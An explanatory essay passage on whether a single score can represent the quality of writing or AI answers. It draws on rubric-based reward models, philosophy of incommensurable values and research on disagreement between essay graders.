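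An agent that receives only a single combined reward can also pursue only goals that combine the objectives for each essay before averaging across essays. The order can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model writes essays like A half the time and like C the other half, while another always writes essays like B. The first model averages 5 for argument and 5 for style, so the lower of its averages is 5, which beats the second model's 4. But if each essay is scored by its lower rating before averaging, the first model averages 0 and the second averages 4. Combining first suits essays, because a reader who gets an unreadable essay with a good argument isn't helped by someone else getting a well-written essay with a bad one. A company that wants to limit the share of all its chatbot's answers that contain invented facts needs to average first.

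The best reason to keep separate scores is that priorities change. If a college decides to give argument more weight, it can recalculate applicants' totals from separate ratings, but if it kept only overall scores, it has to reread the essays. Similarly, an AI agent trained on a single reward has to learn again when that reward changes. An agent that learns about each objective separately can prepare for many different trade-offs. Its separate estimates can also help explain a choice, for instance by showing that a slightly slower route halved the risk of a collision. Learning about objectives separately usually takes more computation.

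Even the agents that Vamplew and colleagues recommend combine their rewards into one number when they choose an action. Richard Sutton told Vamplew and colleagues in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Sutton is right if preferences are consistent and the purpose is fixed, but there is good reason to keep the rewards separate if an agent's purpose may change.

### Lists in AI training

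Some reward models predict several named ratings. In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, people rated chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and reward models trained on these data predict all five. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts 19 ratings, and a small additional network sets their weights based on the prompt. It picked the preferred answer more often than the ordinary reward model its developers started from. Weights that depend on the prompt can give more weight to argument in a debating speech and to organisation in safety instructions. But for any one prompt, ArmoRM uses a weighted sum, so it could never put essay B first.

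More recent systems give a language model a rubric and have it judge the work. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of such rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish analytic rubrics, which rate each dimension of quality, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test medical advice from chatbots, uses atomic rubrics. It has 5,000 realistic conversations. Doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for them, or nearly ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth points, which are negative if it describes a fault. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. HealthBench also groups the criteria under five headings, such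 as accuracy and completeness, so developers can see a score for each heading as well as a total.

A total score can hide serious failures. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower and they remained unreliable in emergencies. OpenAI's 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, covers the documentation, medical research and consultations about care that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three doctors write and revise the rubric for each example.

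### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models directly on rubric scores. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model used a reference answer to write a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of the list. The weights are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls.

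One of their rubrics shows the danger of adding up weighted criteria. The question asks how much bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Two criteria are essential, including the recommendation of a safe first dose, three are important, one is optional and one is a pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose gets 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that recommends the safe dose but misses two important criteria and the optional one gets only 0.68. The answer with the wrong dose scores higher, just as style can make up for a fabricated source in an essay graded by a weighted sum. Some developers use vetoes to prevent this. Chen and colleagues describe one such system, Rubicon, which also has a library of more than 10,000 criteria.

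In the other version, the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, beating training on a judge's ratings without a list by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The GPQA-Diamond result matters because HealthBench grades with rubrics, which might favour models trained on them. In both versions the model receives only one number for each answer. The gains therefore show that a list can help a judge give a better number, but not whether a model would learn more from several numbers.

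A smaller experiment by Gunjal and colleagues helps separate the effect of the list from that of the reference answer. They trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Lists written without a reference gave 32.0%, and lists based on one gave 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from the doctors' own lists. So the list added about eight points without a reference answer and about four with one.

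The importance labels made little difference. In another experiment, removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. This may be because answers that do well on some criteria tend to do well on the others, so most sets of weights give similar rankings. A criterion's weight is also a poor guide to its influence, which depends on how much the ratings vary. If every essay gets 3 or 4 for ideas but anything from 1 to 5 for handwriting, handwriting can affect the ranking more than ideas, even when ideas count double. Chen and colleagues describe PAPO, a training method that avoids this problem by rescaling the scores on each criterion separately before combining them.

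### How short can the list be?

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a short list can capture much of what people prefer. The researchers gave a language model pairs of answers and asked it to write criteria that explained why people preferred one to the other. If a judge using the criteria picked the wrong answer, the model revised them, and a selection step then removed criteria that overlapped. After only 70 pairs, the process converged on about 60 criteria, which the researchers grouped under five headings.

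Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, scored 80.9% with this rubric on RewardBench2, which tests how well judges pick out the better answers. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues conclude that the information needed to match human preferences is highly compressible. But the rubric added only 6.5 points to the judge's score, so the judge could already do most of the task without it. The result is good evidence that 60 criteria can guide a capable judge, but much weaker evidence that five scores could replace the judgement.

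Researchers disagree about whether the same list can serve every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information. It did worse than lists written for each prompt because it missed what particular questions required. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, got better results from a fixed list by introducing its criteria one at a time. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on each criterion. An answer's score on a criterion is the fraction of the other seven answers it beats, and its reward is the weighted sum of these scores.

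On short stories, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with Rubrics as Rewards. Three professional annotators, who compared 500 pairs each, preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. Most of this gain came from comparing answers instead of rating them, since a model trained with comparisons but without gradually introducing the criteria still won 69.6% of the time. On HealthBench, where many criteria are easier to check, introducing the criteria gradually mattered more. It improved the score by 13.4% without comparisons, against 14.6% for the full method.

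The HealthBench model used the same 13 criteria for every conversation, yet it beat the 13.5% improvement of a model trained on lists written for each conversation. The gap was much larger, at 25.4% against 10.5%, on the part of the benchmark whose criteria several doctors had confirmed. A short fixed list can therefore work well within one field. But Motwani and colleagues drew the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the list suited the test well. For short stories they used a different list, with criteria such as plot coherence and character development.

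## The view that no fixed set of numbers is enough

A list of criteria that suits medical advice or short stories may still miss what matters most about the next piece of writing. Some philosophers and education researchers therefore doubt that any fixed set of numbers can replace a judgement. The philosophers argue that some pairs of works can't be ranked. Researchers who study grading find that teachers often discover their criteria as they read. Critics of measurement add that numbers are easy to use in different settings only because they leave out context, and that people who are guided by a score can end up wanting the score itself.

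### Works that have no ranking

Suppose another student answers the question about the main street with a memoir of Saturdays at her grandfather's fruit stall. The editor of the school magazine has room for only one piece and wants the better piece of writing. After reading both several times, he thinks neither is better. The first student then revises the street essay by moving the answer about ambulances next to the objection. The revised essay is clearly better than the original, but the editor still doesn't think it is better than the memoir.

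Philosophers call the reasoning that follows the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither the original street essay nor the memoir is better than the other.
2. The revised street essay is better than the original.
3. The revised street essay is not better than the memoir.
4. If the original and the memoir were equally good, anything better than the original would also be better than the memoir. The revised essay isn't, so the original and the memoir are not equally good.

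The memoir is therefore neither better nor worse than the original, nor equal to it. No single score can represent this, because different scores would rank one above the other, and equal scores would place the revised essay, which scores higher than the original, above the memoir as well.

Joseph Raz made the argument using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and Derek Parfit used two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an early version came from Howard Raiffa, who later helped work out when it makes sense to add criteria together.

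Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if they have no common unit, and works are incomparable if they can't be ranked against each other. A superb memoir can be better than a dreadful essay even if no unit measures both. Works are also incomparable only in a particular respect. The editor may be unable to rank the two pieces as writing, but he could easily choose one to read out at a council meeting about traffic.

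One objection is that the memoir really is better or worse, and the editor just can't tell. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with a choice between coffee and tea. Someone can taste both and like neither more, even though they would prefer a slightly more fragrant tea to the first tea but not to the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about their own taste they are missing. In Chang's other example, which is closer to grading, a committee studies two philosophers' work at length and concludes that neither shows more talent. This is weaker evidence, because a committee can overlook something in a book.

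Chang also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. If two careers are very different, a large enough salary makes the first better than the second, and a small enough salary makes it worse. Chang thinks that a one-dollar raise can never turn the worse career into the better one, so at some salary the first must be neither better nor worse than the second. The two can't be equal at that salary either, because 50 cents less would then make the first career worse and 50 cents more would make it better, a difference of only a dollar. The same reasoning would apply to an essay that improves one comma at a time.

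Arguments that rely on tiny steps can go wrong, though. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet some men are bald. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, thinks that hard comparisons are vague in the way that baldness is. In a series of hundreds of versions of the street essay, each slightly better than the last, the worst is clearly worse than the memoir and the best is clearly better. Raz would say it is false that the versions in between are better than the memoir and false that they are worse, while Broome would say that each claim is neither true nor false. If Broome is right, the third step of the small-improvement argument fails, because the claim that the revised essay is not better than the memoir isn't true.

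Broome relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. By this principle, if it is false that the memoir is better than the essay, but not false that the essay is better than the memoir, then the essay is better. He defends the principle by imagining a prize for the greater of two candidates. If the first is definitely not the greater and the second might be, the judges know to choose the second.

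Suppose Raz is right about the middle versions, but the upper boundary of this middle zone is vague. For a borderline version, it is false that the memoir is better, but not false that the version is better. The principle then implies that the version is better, which contradicts the assumption that it is borderline. The zone must therefore have sharp edges, and a single comma could take an essay from definitely not better to definitely better. Broome finds this implausible and concludes that the whole zone is vague. He admits that his own view also leaves a sharp edge, between versions that are definitely better and versions that are not definitely better, and calls it the lesser evil. Other philosophers have published many counterexamples to the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without relying on it.

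The dispute matters less for scores than for philosophy. On either view, the editor has not ranked the two pieces, and a single score ranks or ties them anyway. The scorer has a better justification for this if the comparison is vague. A country that sets the age of adulthood at 18 makes a vague idea precise because it needs a rule, and a school can do the same with "better piece of writing". But the score is then partly the school's decision, and someone who reads it as a report of the editor's judgement will be misled.

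Chang rejects both views. She thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, although neither is more creative and they are not equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, and a chain of sculptors, each only slightly different from the next, links the terrible sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't make a comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the chain, including Michelangelo. She describes the two artists as "on a par". Two numbers can't be on a par, so a single score can't represent this relation either.

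Elizabeth Anderson questions why anyone would want the ranking. She calls ranking all works of art "foolish, boring, and stultifying", and holds that there is no truth about which work is better if comparing them serves no practical purpose. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare such things, as the editor with one page to fill does. A teacher who returns the memoir and the street essay with comments on each may have no such need. Anderson's argument is therefore more persuasive about routine classroom grading than about competitions and admissions.

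### How many scores an incomplete ranking needs

Incomparable works are hard to represent with a single score, but a short list of scores can often represent them. For example, an editor could keep two scores, one giving most weight to evidence and the other to feeling.

| Piece | Evidence first | Feeling first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original street essay | 2 | 1 |
| Revised street essay | 3 | 2 |
| Memoir | 1 | 3 |

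The rule is that one piece is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high in both columns. The revised essay scores higher than the original in both. The memoir scores higher than either version in one column and lower in the other, so it can't be ranked against them, as the editor thought.

This works in general. Economists say that a set of scores U represents a preference if

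x is at least as good as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U

*Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) cites a theorem by Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every transitive preference, however incomplete, has such a set. The proof makes one score for each essay z, which is 1 for every essay at least as good as z (including z itself) and 0 for the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x gets a 1 wherever y does. If x is not at least as good as y, then y gets a 1 and x gets a 0 on the score made for y. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) traces similar results for gambles to the economist Robert Aumann.

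A set of scores can also represent vagueness. On a popular theory, a vague statement is true if it is true under every reasonable way of making its words precise. One way to make "better piece of writing" precise is to fix how much weight feeling gets relative to evidence. If each weighting produces a score, the memoir is definitely better than an essay only when it scores higher under every reasonable weighting.

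The set of scores may have to be large. The proof uses one score per essay, but *Standard Examples as Subposets of Posets* (Biró, Hamburger and Pór, 2013) cites a theorem that n items never need more than n/2 scores if n is at least four. Some rankings need that many, so 100 essays could require 50 scores.

Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives an example with six items that need three scores. In terms of essays, there are three weak ones, a, b and c, and three strong ones, A, B and C. Each strong essay beats the two weak essays with different letters, but has no ranking against the weak essay with its own letter. To show that A doesn't beat a, some score must put a above A. That score can't also put b above B. Since A beats b and B beats a, it would have to satisfy

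a > A ≥ b > B ≥ a

which is impossible. Each of the three pairs therefore needs its own score, and 50 such pairs would need 50.

A real pile of essays seems unlikely to have this pattern, because whatever makes an essay better than two weak ones usually makes it better than a third. However, large sets with this pattern are common among random rankings. *Forcing Posets with Large Dimension to Contain Large Standard Examples* (2014) reports that almost all very large random rankings of a certain two-level kind need close to the maximum number of scores. But its bound is informative only for piles with more essays than the observable universe has atoms, so it can't be used to infer how many scores a class of 30 needs.

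Candeal also shows that if there are infinitely many of these pairs, no finite set of scores is enough. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that no fixed list is enough. For the claim to hold, works that need new scores would have to keep arriving, and incomparability alone doesn't imply that they will.

Even a single number handles incomparable works better than critics tend to allow. If each essay's score is the number of essays it beats, a preferred essay still gets the higher score, so the count passes the order test. As Alcantud and colleagues point out, the highest scorer on such a scale is always a work that no other work beats. But the score doesn't show which rankings the grader made and which it added.

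Leaving works unranked creates a problem that an editor who followed a single score would never face. Suppose the editor feels free to choose either of two incomparable pieces. He could accept the revised street essay, swap it for the memoir, and then swap the memoir for the original street essay. Each swap seems permissible, but he ends up with a worse piece than he started with. Broome replies that an editor who prints the memoir in place of the revised essay has also rejected anything worse than the revised essay, and should stick to that decision unless he is willing to disown it.

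### Criteria that emerge in the reading

If graders kept finding new things to value, new works would keep needing new scores. Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, argued in *Formative Assessment and the Design of Instructional Systems* (1989) that graders have many latent criteria, which they apply only when something in a work departs from what they expected. A grader may never think about tone until a student sneers at the market traders in an essay about the main street.

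In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), Sadler applied this to the common practice of giving students the criteria in advance. A grader who notices the sneering must either ignore it and give a score that misstates their opinion, or mark the essay down and break a promise to the student. Adding tone to next year's list helps only until another essay has a quality the list omits. Sadler also observed that a piece can be brilliant overall without being outstanding on each listed criterion. Wiseman had made much the same complaint about marking criterion by criterion.

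Sadler makes a good argument against fixed criteria, but it doesn't count against a single overall rating. Sadler himself favours holistic judgement. A grader who gives one number can lower it for sneering without having listed tone beforehand, although nobody who sees only the number will know that tone affected it.

Bob Broad tried to find out how many criteria teachers use. For *What We Really Value* (2003), he studied the first-year writing programme at an American university he calls City University. He interviewed teachers, and he recorded and transcribed their discussions of sample work and the meetings at which groups of three decided whether students' portfolios should pass. He identified 89 considerations that affected their judgements, about eleven times the number of criteria on Diederich's scale. Of the 89, 46 concerned the writing itself and 22 concerned its context, such as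 what the teachers imagined the student to be like.

The number 89 depends partly on how finely Broad divided the teachers' remarks. It also pools the views of many people, and no teacher weighed all 89 criteria for each portfolio. The discussions ended in a pass or a fail, so the length of the list doesn't show that the decision needed a score with many parts. Broad proposes that each programme draw up a map of its criteria from discussions like these and keep it up to date, which is an argument against borrowing a short rubric from elsewhere but not against using a list.

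Xie and colleagues' list of criteria for chatbot answers soon stopped growing, which is also some evidence that the number of criteria is limited. But they removed overlapping criteria, so their list would grow more slowly than Broad's. Sadler's concern is with rare criteria, and one that matters in only one essay in a thousand would probably not appear in 70 comparisons.

In 1998, Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky questioned whether ratings describe complex performances at all. According to Carr's *A Comparison of the Effects of Analytic and Holistic Rating Scale Types*, they thought that rating scales were too generic to explain an individual performance, and that assessors should write substantive statements about it instead. Carr also cites Vaughan's study of the faults that several graders found in the same essays. Problems with language made up a third of these criticisms for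 one student and all of them for another, so a low rating would have meant different things for the two.

Carr accepts that Delandshere and Petrosky are probably right to some extent, but considers ratings "too useful in describing writing not to be used". The two sides partly have different purposes in mind. Delandshere and Petrosky want an account of the performance, which a rating can't provide, while Carr wants to place students in language courses, which may not require such an account.

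A more serious difficulty for Sadler and Broad is that graders' reasons may be rationalisations. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right and only 12% the pair furthest to the left. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings when they explained their choice. Teachers who discuss a portfolio may likewise be defending an impression they formed for other reasons.

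Broad's transcripts are therefore better evidence of what teachers consider a respectable reason than of what influenced their judgements. Experiments could separate the two, for instance by giving some graders the sneering essay and others the same essay with the sneers removed. If the scores didn't differ, tone would not have been a criterion in practice, whatever the graders said. But a rationalisation can still be useful to a student, who can act on the comment that an essay sneers at its subjects even if the grader rated it low because of the spelling.

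### What a number loses when it travels

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens examine commensuration, the measurement of different kinds of things on one scale. Prices do this to apples and haircuts, and grades do it to memoirs and arguments about traffic. Commensuration turns differences of kind into differences of amount, and it makes information easier to handle by discarding most of it. For example, an official in another city can use a grade of 4 without knowing anything about the street, the student or the teacher.

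Condon's *Why Less Is Not More* describes placement grading at Washington State University, where new students spent two hours writing two pieces and teachers used them to decide which course each student should take. The teachers drew on their knowledge of what successful students in each course could do at the start, and what they learned from the grading helped them plan their classes. A college that buys a national test gets only the scores. Condon and Diane Kelly-Riley also had a set of timed essays scored for placement and then again for critical thinking. The two sets of scores were negatively correlated, so a college that used placement scores to judge critical thinking would have tended to favour students who scored lower for it.

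The teachers at Washington State also reduced each student's writing to a simple result, a choice of course. This did less harm because the people who used the result knew the courses. Much of what a score seems to leave out is knowledge that its first users already have, so more is lost as the score reaches people without that knowledge. A longer list of numbers would have the same problem, since a 2 for organisation also means little to someone who doesn't know the task or the standard.

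Some people refuse on principle to measure certain things on a common scale. Espeland and Stevens describe how Yavapai people in Arizona objected to having their ancestral land weighed against the other costs and benefits of a proposed dam. Raz thinks such refusals are part of valuing certain things, and that someone who would put a price on a month away from their spouse doesn't fully understand companionship. Chang objects that people who refuse to sell a friendship are still comparing it with money, because they rank it far above money. Few teachers feel this way about essays, but some feel it about students, and people easily take a grade on an essay as a judgment of the student.

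In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how people with rich and subtle values enter an institution that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of those values, and come to be guided by that version. A student might at first want to persuade the town to close its main street but, after years of ratings, want mainly to get a 6. Nguyen's own examples include fitness trackers, social media and university rankings.

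A student whose values have been captured by a rating scale has stopped caring about anything the scale leaves out. This is different from cheating or teaching to the test, whose effects researchers can measure in later performance. A student who games the scale still knows what good writing is and pretends to have produced it. Nguyen objects to value capture because the student has let an institution decide what to value in writing, using a standard designed for the institution's convenience, when people should decide this for themselves.

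His book *The Score* (2026) asks why scores are enjoyable in games but deadening at work and school. Players take on a narrow goal because pursuing it is fun, and they can drop it when the game ends. Students can't set their grades aside as easily, because colleges and employers use them too. This suggests that the harm depends less on how many numbers there are than on whether people can set them aside. Some classroom experiments have replaced grades with comments, but a standard phrase that every employer looks for could capture people just as a number does.

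Nguyen gives good reasons to think that value capture happens, but examples can't show how common it is. Scores can also lead people to care about more things. A student who has never thought about organisation may start to notice it because a rubric gives it six points, and may go on caring about it after leaving school.

The main reply to all three writers is that portable scores have great benefits. A college with applicants from hundreds of schools can't know every teacher. If it relied on teachers' descriptions, it would favour students whose teachers wrote well or had friends in the admissions office. A common score, despite its faults, gives an unknown student from an unknown school evidence that a stranger will accept. Comparing different things on a common scale can also help people whose work is traditionally undervalued. In the 1980s Julie Hayward, a cook at a British shipyard,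 won a claim for equal pay after an independent expert compared the demands of her job with those of male painters, joiners and insulation engineers. She would have lost if the tribunal had accepted that cooking and joinery could not be compared.

Numbers also make graders accountable. C. C. Anderson could measure the disagreement between three markers only because they had given marks. If they had each written a paragraph instead, the disagreement would have been much harder to detect, and a student with a harsh marker would have had less evidence for an appeal. This justifies giving a score when strangers have to compare works or check on graders, but not scoring every draft, since a teacher and a student can talk about the writing instead.

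In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues raise similar doubts in AI research, arguing that developers should not treat human preferences as the target for AI systems. People may be unable to rank options when the values involved have no common scale, and preferences leave out the reasons and values behind them. The researchers propose that an AI should instead follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. An AI writing tutor, for example, might decline to write a student's essay even if the student wanted it to. Developers would still have to judge how well each answer met the standards, and with current training methods they would usually turn that judgement into a score.

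## Whether disagreement between graders is error or information

When two graders give the same essay different scores, one of them may have misread it, or they may want different things from an essay. Averaging the scores of more graders helps with misreadings, which tend to cancel out. But if the graders want different things, the average hides that difference, which the student or the college may need to know about.

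### One paper, dozens of marks

In 1912 the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 high schools and analysed 142 replies. Brimi (2011), who repeated the experiment in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, reports that the marks for one paper spanned 37 points on a 100-point scale and those for the other spanned 44. The student's own teacher passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it. Meadows and Billington, who reviewed research on marking for the British exam system, note that Starch and Elliott later found the same disagreement in mathematics and history, so the vagueness of "good English" can't fully explain it.

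Brimi, a high school teacher in Tennessee, wanted to know whether training would help teachers agree on marks. Ninety teachers from 12 schools in one district had learned to use a rubric with seven traits, including ideas, organisation and word choice. He asked them to turn the traits into a 100-point scale and mark the same student paper, which argued for banning abortion. Eighty-nine returned the paper, and 73 of them used the 100-point scale. Their marks ranged from 50 to 96, with an average of 81, and included 30 different scores. Ten teachers gave the paper an A, 18 a B, 30 a C, nine a D and six an F.

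The range exaggerates how much typical teachers disagreed, because a range grows with the number of people marking. The standard deviation of Brimi's marks was 9.6 points, and 73 draws from a bell curve with that standard deviation usually span about 45 points. Starch's 1919 textbook, *Educational Psychology*, reports that half the marks for one of the 1912 papers lay between 75 and 85. Even so, if Brimi's marks roughly followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them fell between 72 and 91, which in that district means anything from a D to a B.

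Brimi blames much of the spread on teachers who didn't understand assessment, and some of his evidence supports this. One teacher gave the paper 4 out of 6 for several traits, which is "effective" on the rubric, and then converted each 4 into 9 points out of 14. That is 64%, a failing mark. This teacher may have had the same opinion of the writing as a colleague who passed it, but used the numbers differently.

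Other disagreements were about writing. Several teachers took off marks because the student delayed her main claim, although Brimi considers delay a sensible strategy for a controversial subject. Others objected to her use of "you" in the opening scene, and one treated it as the main reason to fail her. The street essay, which makes its claim in the fourth sentence, would divide these teachers in the same way without any of them misreading it.

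Brimi also admits that some teachers may have marked the student's position on abortion instead of her writing. That would be a real and stable difference between graders, but no school should want it in the score. So even when disagreement carries information about the graders, somebody has to decide whether it is relevant to the grade.

Brimi's experiment can't show how much each of these causes contributed, because all the teachers marked the same single paper. A teacher who marks everything harshly and a teacher who dislikes delayed claims may both give that paper a 70. The experiment also can't measure reliability, because that requires comparing the disagreement about each paper with the differences between papers.

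### Separating harshness, taste and inconsistency

Starch had already tried to separate the causes of disagreement by having ten instructors in one department each mark ten English papers. On average, a mark differed from the mean for its paper by 5.3 points. The average for teachers in different schools was 5.4, so differences between schools added only about 0.1 points. The ten instructors gave one weak paper marks from 20 to 68.

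Starch then compared the instructors' general standards. The harshest averaged 13.2 points below the overall mean, and the most lenient 6.4 points above it. When he shifted each instructor's marks to remove these differences, the average deviation fell from 5.3 to 4.3, so he attributed 1 point of the deviation to harshness or leniency. To measure inconsistency, he had teachers re-mark papers they had already graded, without knowing their earlier marks. After he allowed for a general shift in standards, the average deviation between the two markings was 1.75 points. He attributed the remaining 2.55 points to teachers giving different credit or penalties for the same features of a paper.

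Starch's subtraction is rough, because the spreads from independent sources of variation add as squares. If the squares are subtracted instead, harshness accounts for more of the variation than his figures suggest and inconsistency for less, but differences in what teachers reward are still the largest source. Teachers who remembered a paper may also have repeated their old mark, which would make inconsistency look too small.

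A school can correct for a teacher's harshness if it knows how that teacher marks other papers, and it can reduce inconsistency by having papers marked more than once. Neither measure will resolve the disagreement between a teacher who rewards a daring argument and one who penalises a late main claim. If Starch's estimates are roughly right, such stable differences in taste account for more of the disagreement than teachers' inconsistency does.

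### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, looked for patterns in these tastes. Their 53 readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Each reader graded 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability on a nine-grade scale. The researchers hoped their results would eventually help college admissions readers agree, but in this study they wanted to see how readers' opinions differ when nobody tells them what to look for.

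Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven different grades out of a possible nine, and no paper received fewer than five. These figures partly reflect the large number of readers. If grades follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two steps, 53 readers who agreed very well, with a correlation of .8, would still give a typical paper about five different grades.

The median correlation between two readers, .31, is a better measure of how little they agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that one reader's grades predicted another's perfectly, and 0 that they were no help at all. For grades that follow a bell curve, a correlation of .31 means that two readers would agree about which of two papers was better only 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they each tossed a coin.

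Diederich and colleagues looked for groups of like-minded readers using factor analysis, which searches for a few hidden influences that could explain a large table of correlations. Researchers usually use it to see which tests measure the same ability, but this study applied it to people. The 53 readers formed 1,378 pairs, and each pair's correlation showed how similarly the two readers graded.

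Suppose, for example, that two graders favour argument and two favour organisation. Marks from graders who favour the same thing correlate at .6, and marks from graders who favour different things correlate at .2. A general factor shared by all four can explain the .2 if each grader's marks correlate with it at about .45, since .45 × .45 is about .2. Marks from graders with the same taste correlate .4 higher than this factor predicts, so each pair also needs a factor of its own. Squaring a grader's correlation with a factor gives the share of variation in that grader's marks that the factor explains. For each grader, 20% of the variation is general agreement, 40% is the taste shared with the like-minded colleague, and the remaining 40% is the grader's alone.

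In the real data, Diederich and colleagues found a substantial core of agreement about the papers' general merit. They also found five schools of thought among the readers, which later shaped Diederich's scale: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. Readers from the ideas school would probably have liked the street essay, and readers from the form school, who cared about organisation, probably would not have. The groupings come from the grades, but their names come from the readers' comments, which may not give their real reasons for grading as they did.

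A reader's profession was a poor predictor of their taste. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another, so a college that invited a lawyer or a scientist onto its panel would not have added a standard distinctive to that profession.

In Diederich and colleagues' study, more than half of the variation in grades belonged to neither the common core nor any school of readers. They describe this remainder as a mixture of random error and individual readers' preferences. Researchers can't separate the two when each reader grades a paper only once, because a tired reader and a reader with unusual but firm opinions both appear to disagree with everyone else. Researchers often call the whole remainder error, but Starch's regrading experiment suggests that a good part of it would recur if the same readers graded the papers again.

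In 1950 Warren Torgerson and Bert Green applied the same method to fewer readers and essays in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* and found one large general factor with only weak groupings. Much of the apparent conflict with the 1961 result may come from how the results are described. For the four invented graders, an account with no general factor and two schools whose tastes correlate at .33 predicts exactly the same correlations as the account with a general factor. Choosing between "one common standard with variations" and "several overlapping standards" is therefore partly a choice of how to present the data.

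The study with 300 papers is better evidence that schools of thought exist than the study with 38 essays, because chance affects its correlations less. Two readers with unrelated tastes will often show a correlation of about .16 in either direction by chance when they grade 38 essays, but only about .06 when they grade 300.

Bob Broad, who later counted 89 considerations in teachers' discussions, criticised the 1961 study as an attempt to "simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing. Haswell once made a similar criticism, but changed his mind after reading Diederich's unpublished work, which includes a report from the 1940s that condemned "the whole system of marks in courses". Broad's complaint fits later uses of the five factors better than the study itself, which recorded how much readers disagreed. A rubric built on the five factors leaves out the preferences that didn't belong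 to any school, and graders who follow it have to suppress them.

### What averaging can and cannot do

A correlation of .31 is low, but by the Spearman–Brown formula a large enough panel can still produce a very reliable score. The formula treats a share r of the variation in each grader's marks as a standard that all the graders have in common, and the rest as the grader's own. Averaging the marks of n graders leaves the common part as it was and divides the individual part by n. Rearranged, the formula shows that to reach a reliability of R, a panel needs

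n = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

graders. With r at .31, this gives 8.9 for a reliability of .8 and 20.0 for .9, or about nine and twenty graders. All 53 readers together would reach .96. In the University of Hawai‘i's placement test, where readers worked from a shared rubric, one rating had a reliability of about .5, and at that level four graders are enough for .8. But a higher correlation doesn't reveal whether a rubric has prevented mistakes or persuaded graders to put aside their own standards.

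The formula holds only if graders' departures from the common standard are unrelated to each other. Graders from the same school of thought depart from it in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't cancel their shared taste. The average score from twenty graders in the ideas school will be very stable, but it will still reflect that school's taste.

Another problem arises when graders value different qualities. Suppose half of a panel cares about argument and half about organisation, and they rate three essays from 1 to 6.

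| Essay | Argument graders | Organisation graders | Panel average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Street essay | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Middling essay | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neat essay with thin reasons | 2 | 6 | 4 |

These are group averages. If individual graders' scores vary around them with a standard deviation of 1, a panel of 50 graders from each group will give the street essay an average within about 0.2 of 4 almost every time. Adding more graders would only make that average more precise, even though neither group thinks the essay deserves a 4.

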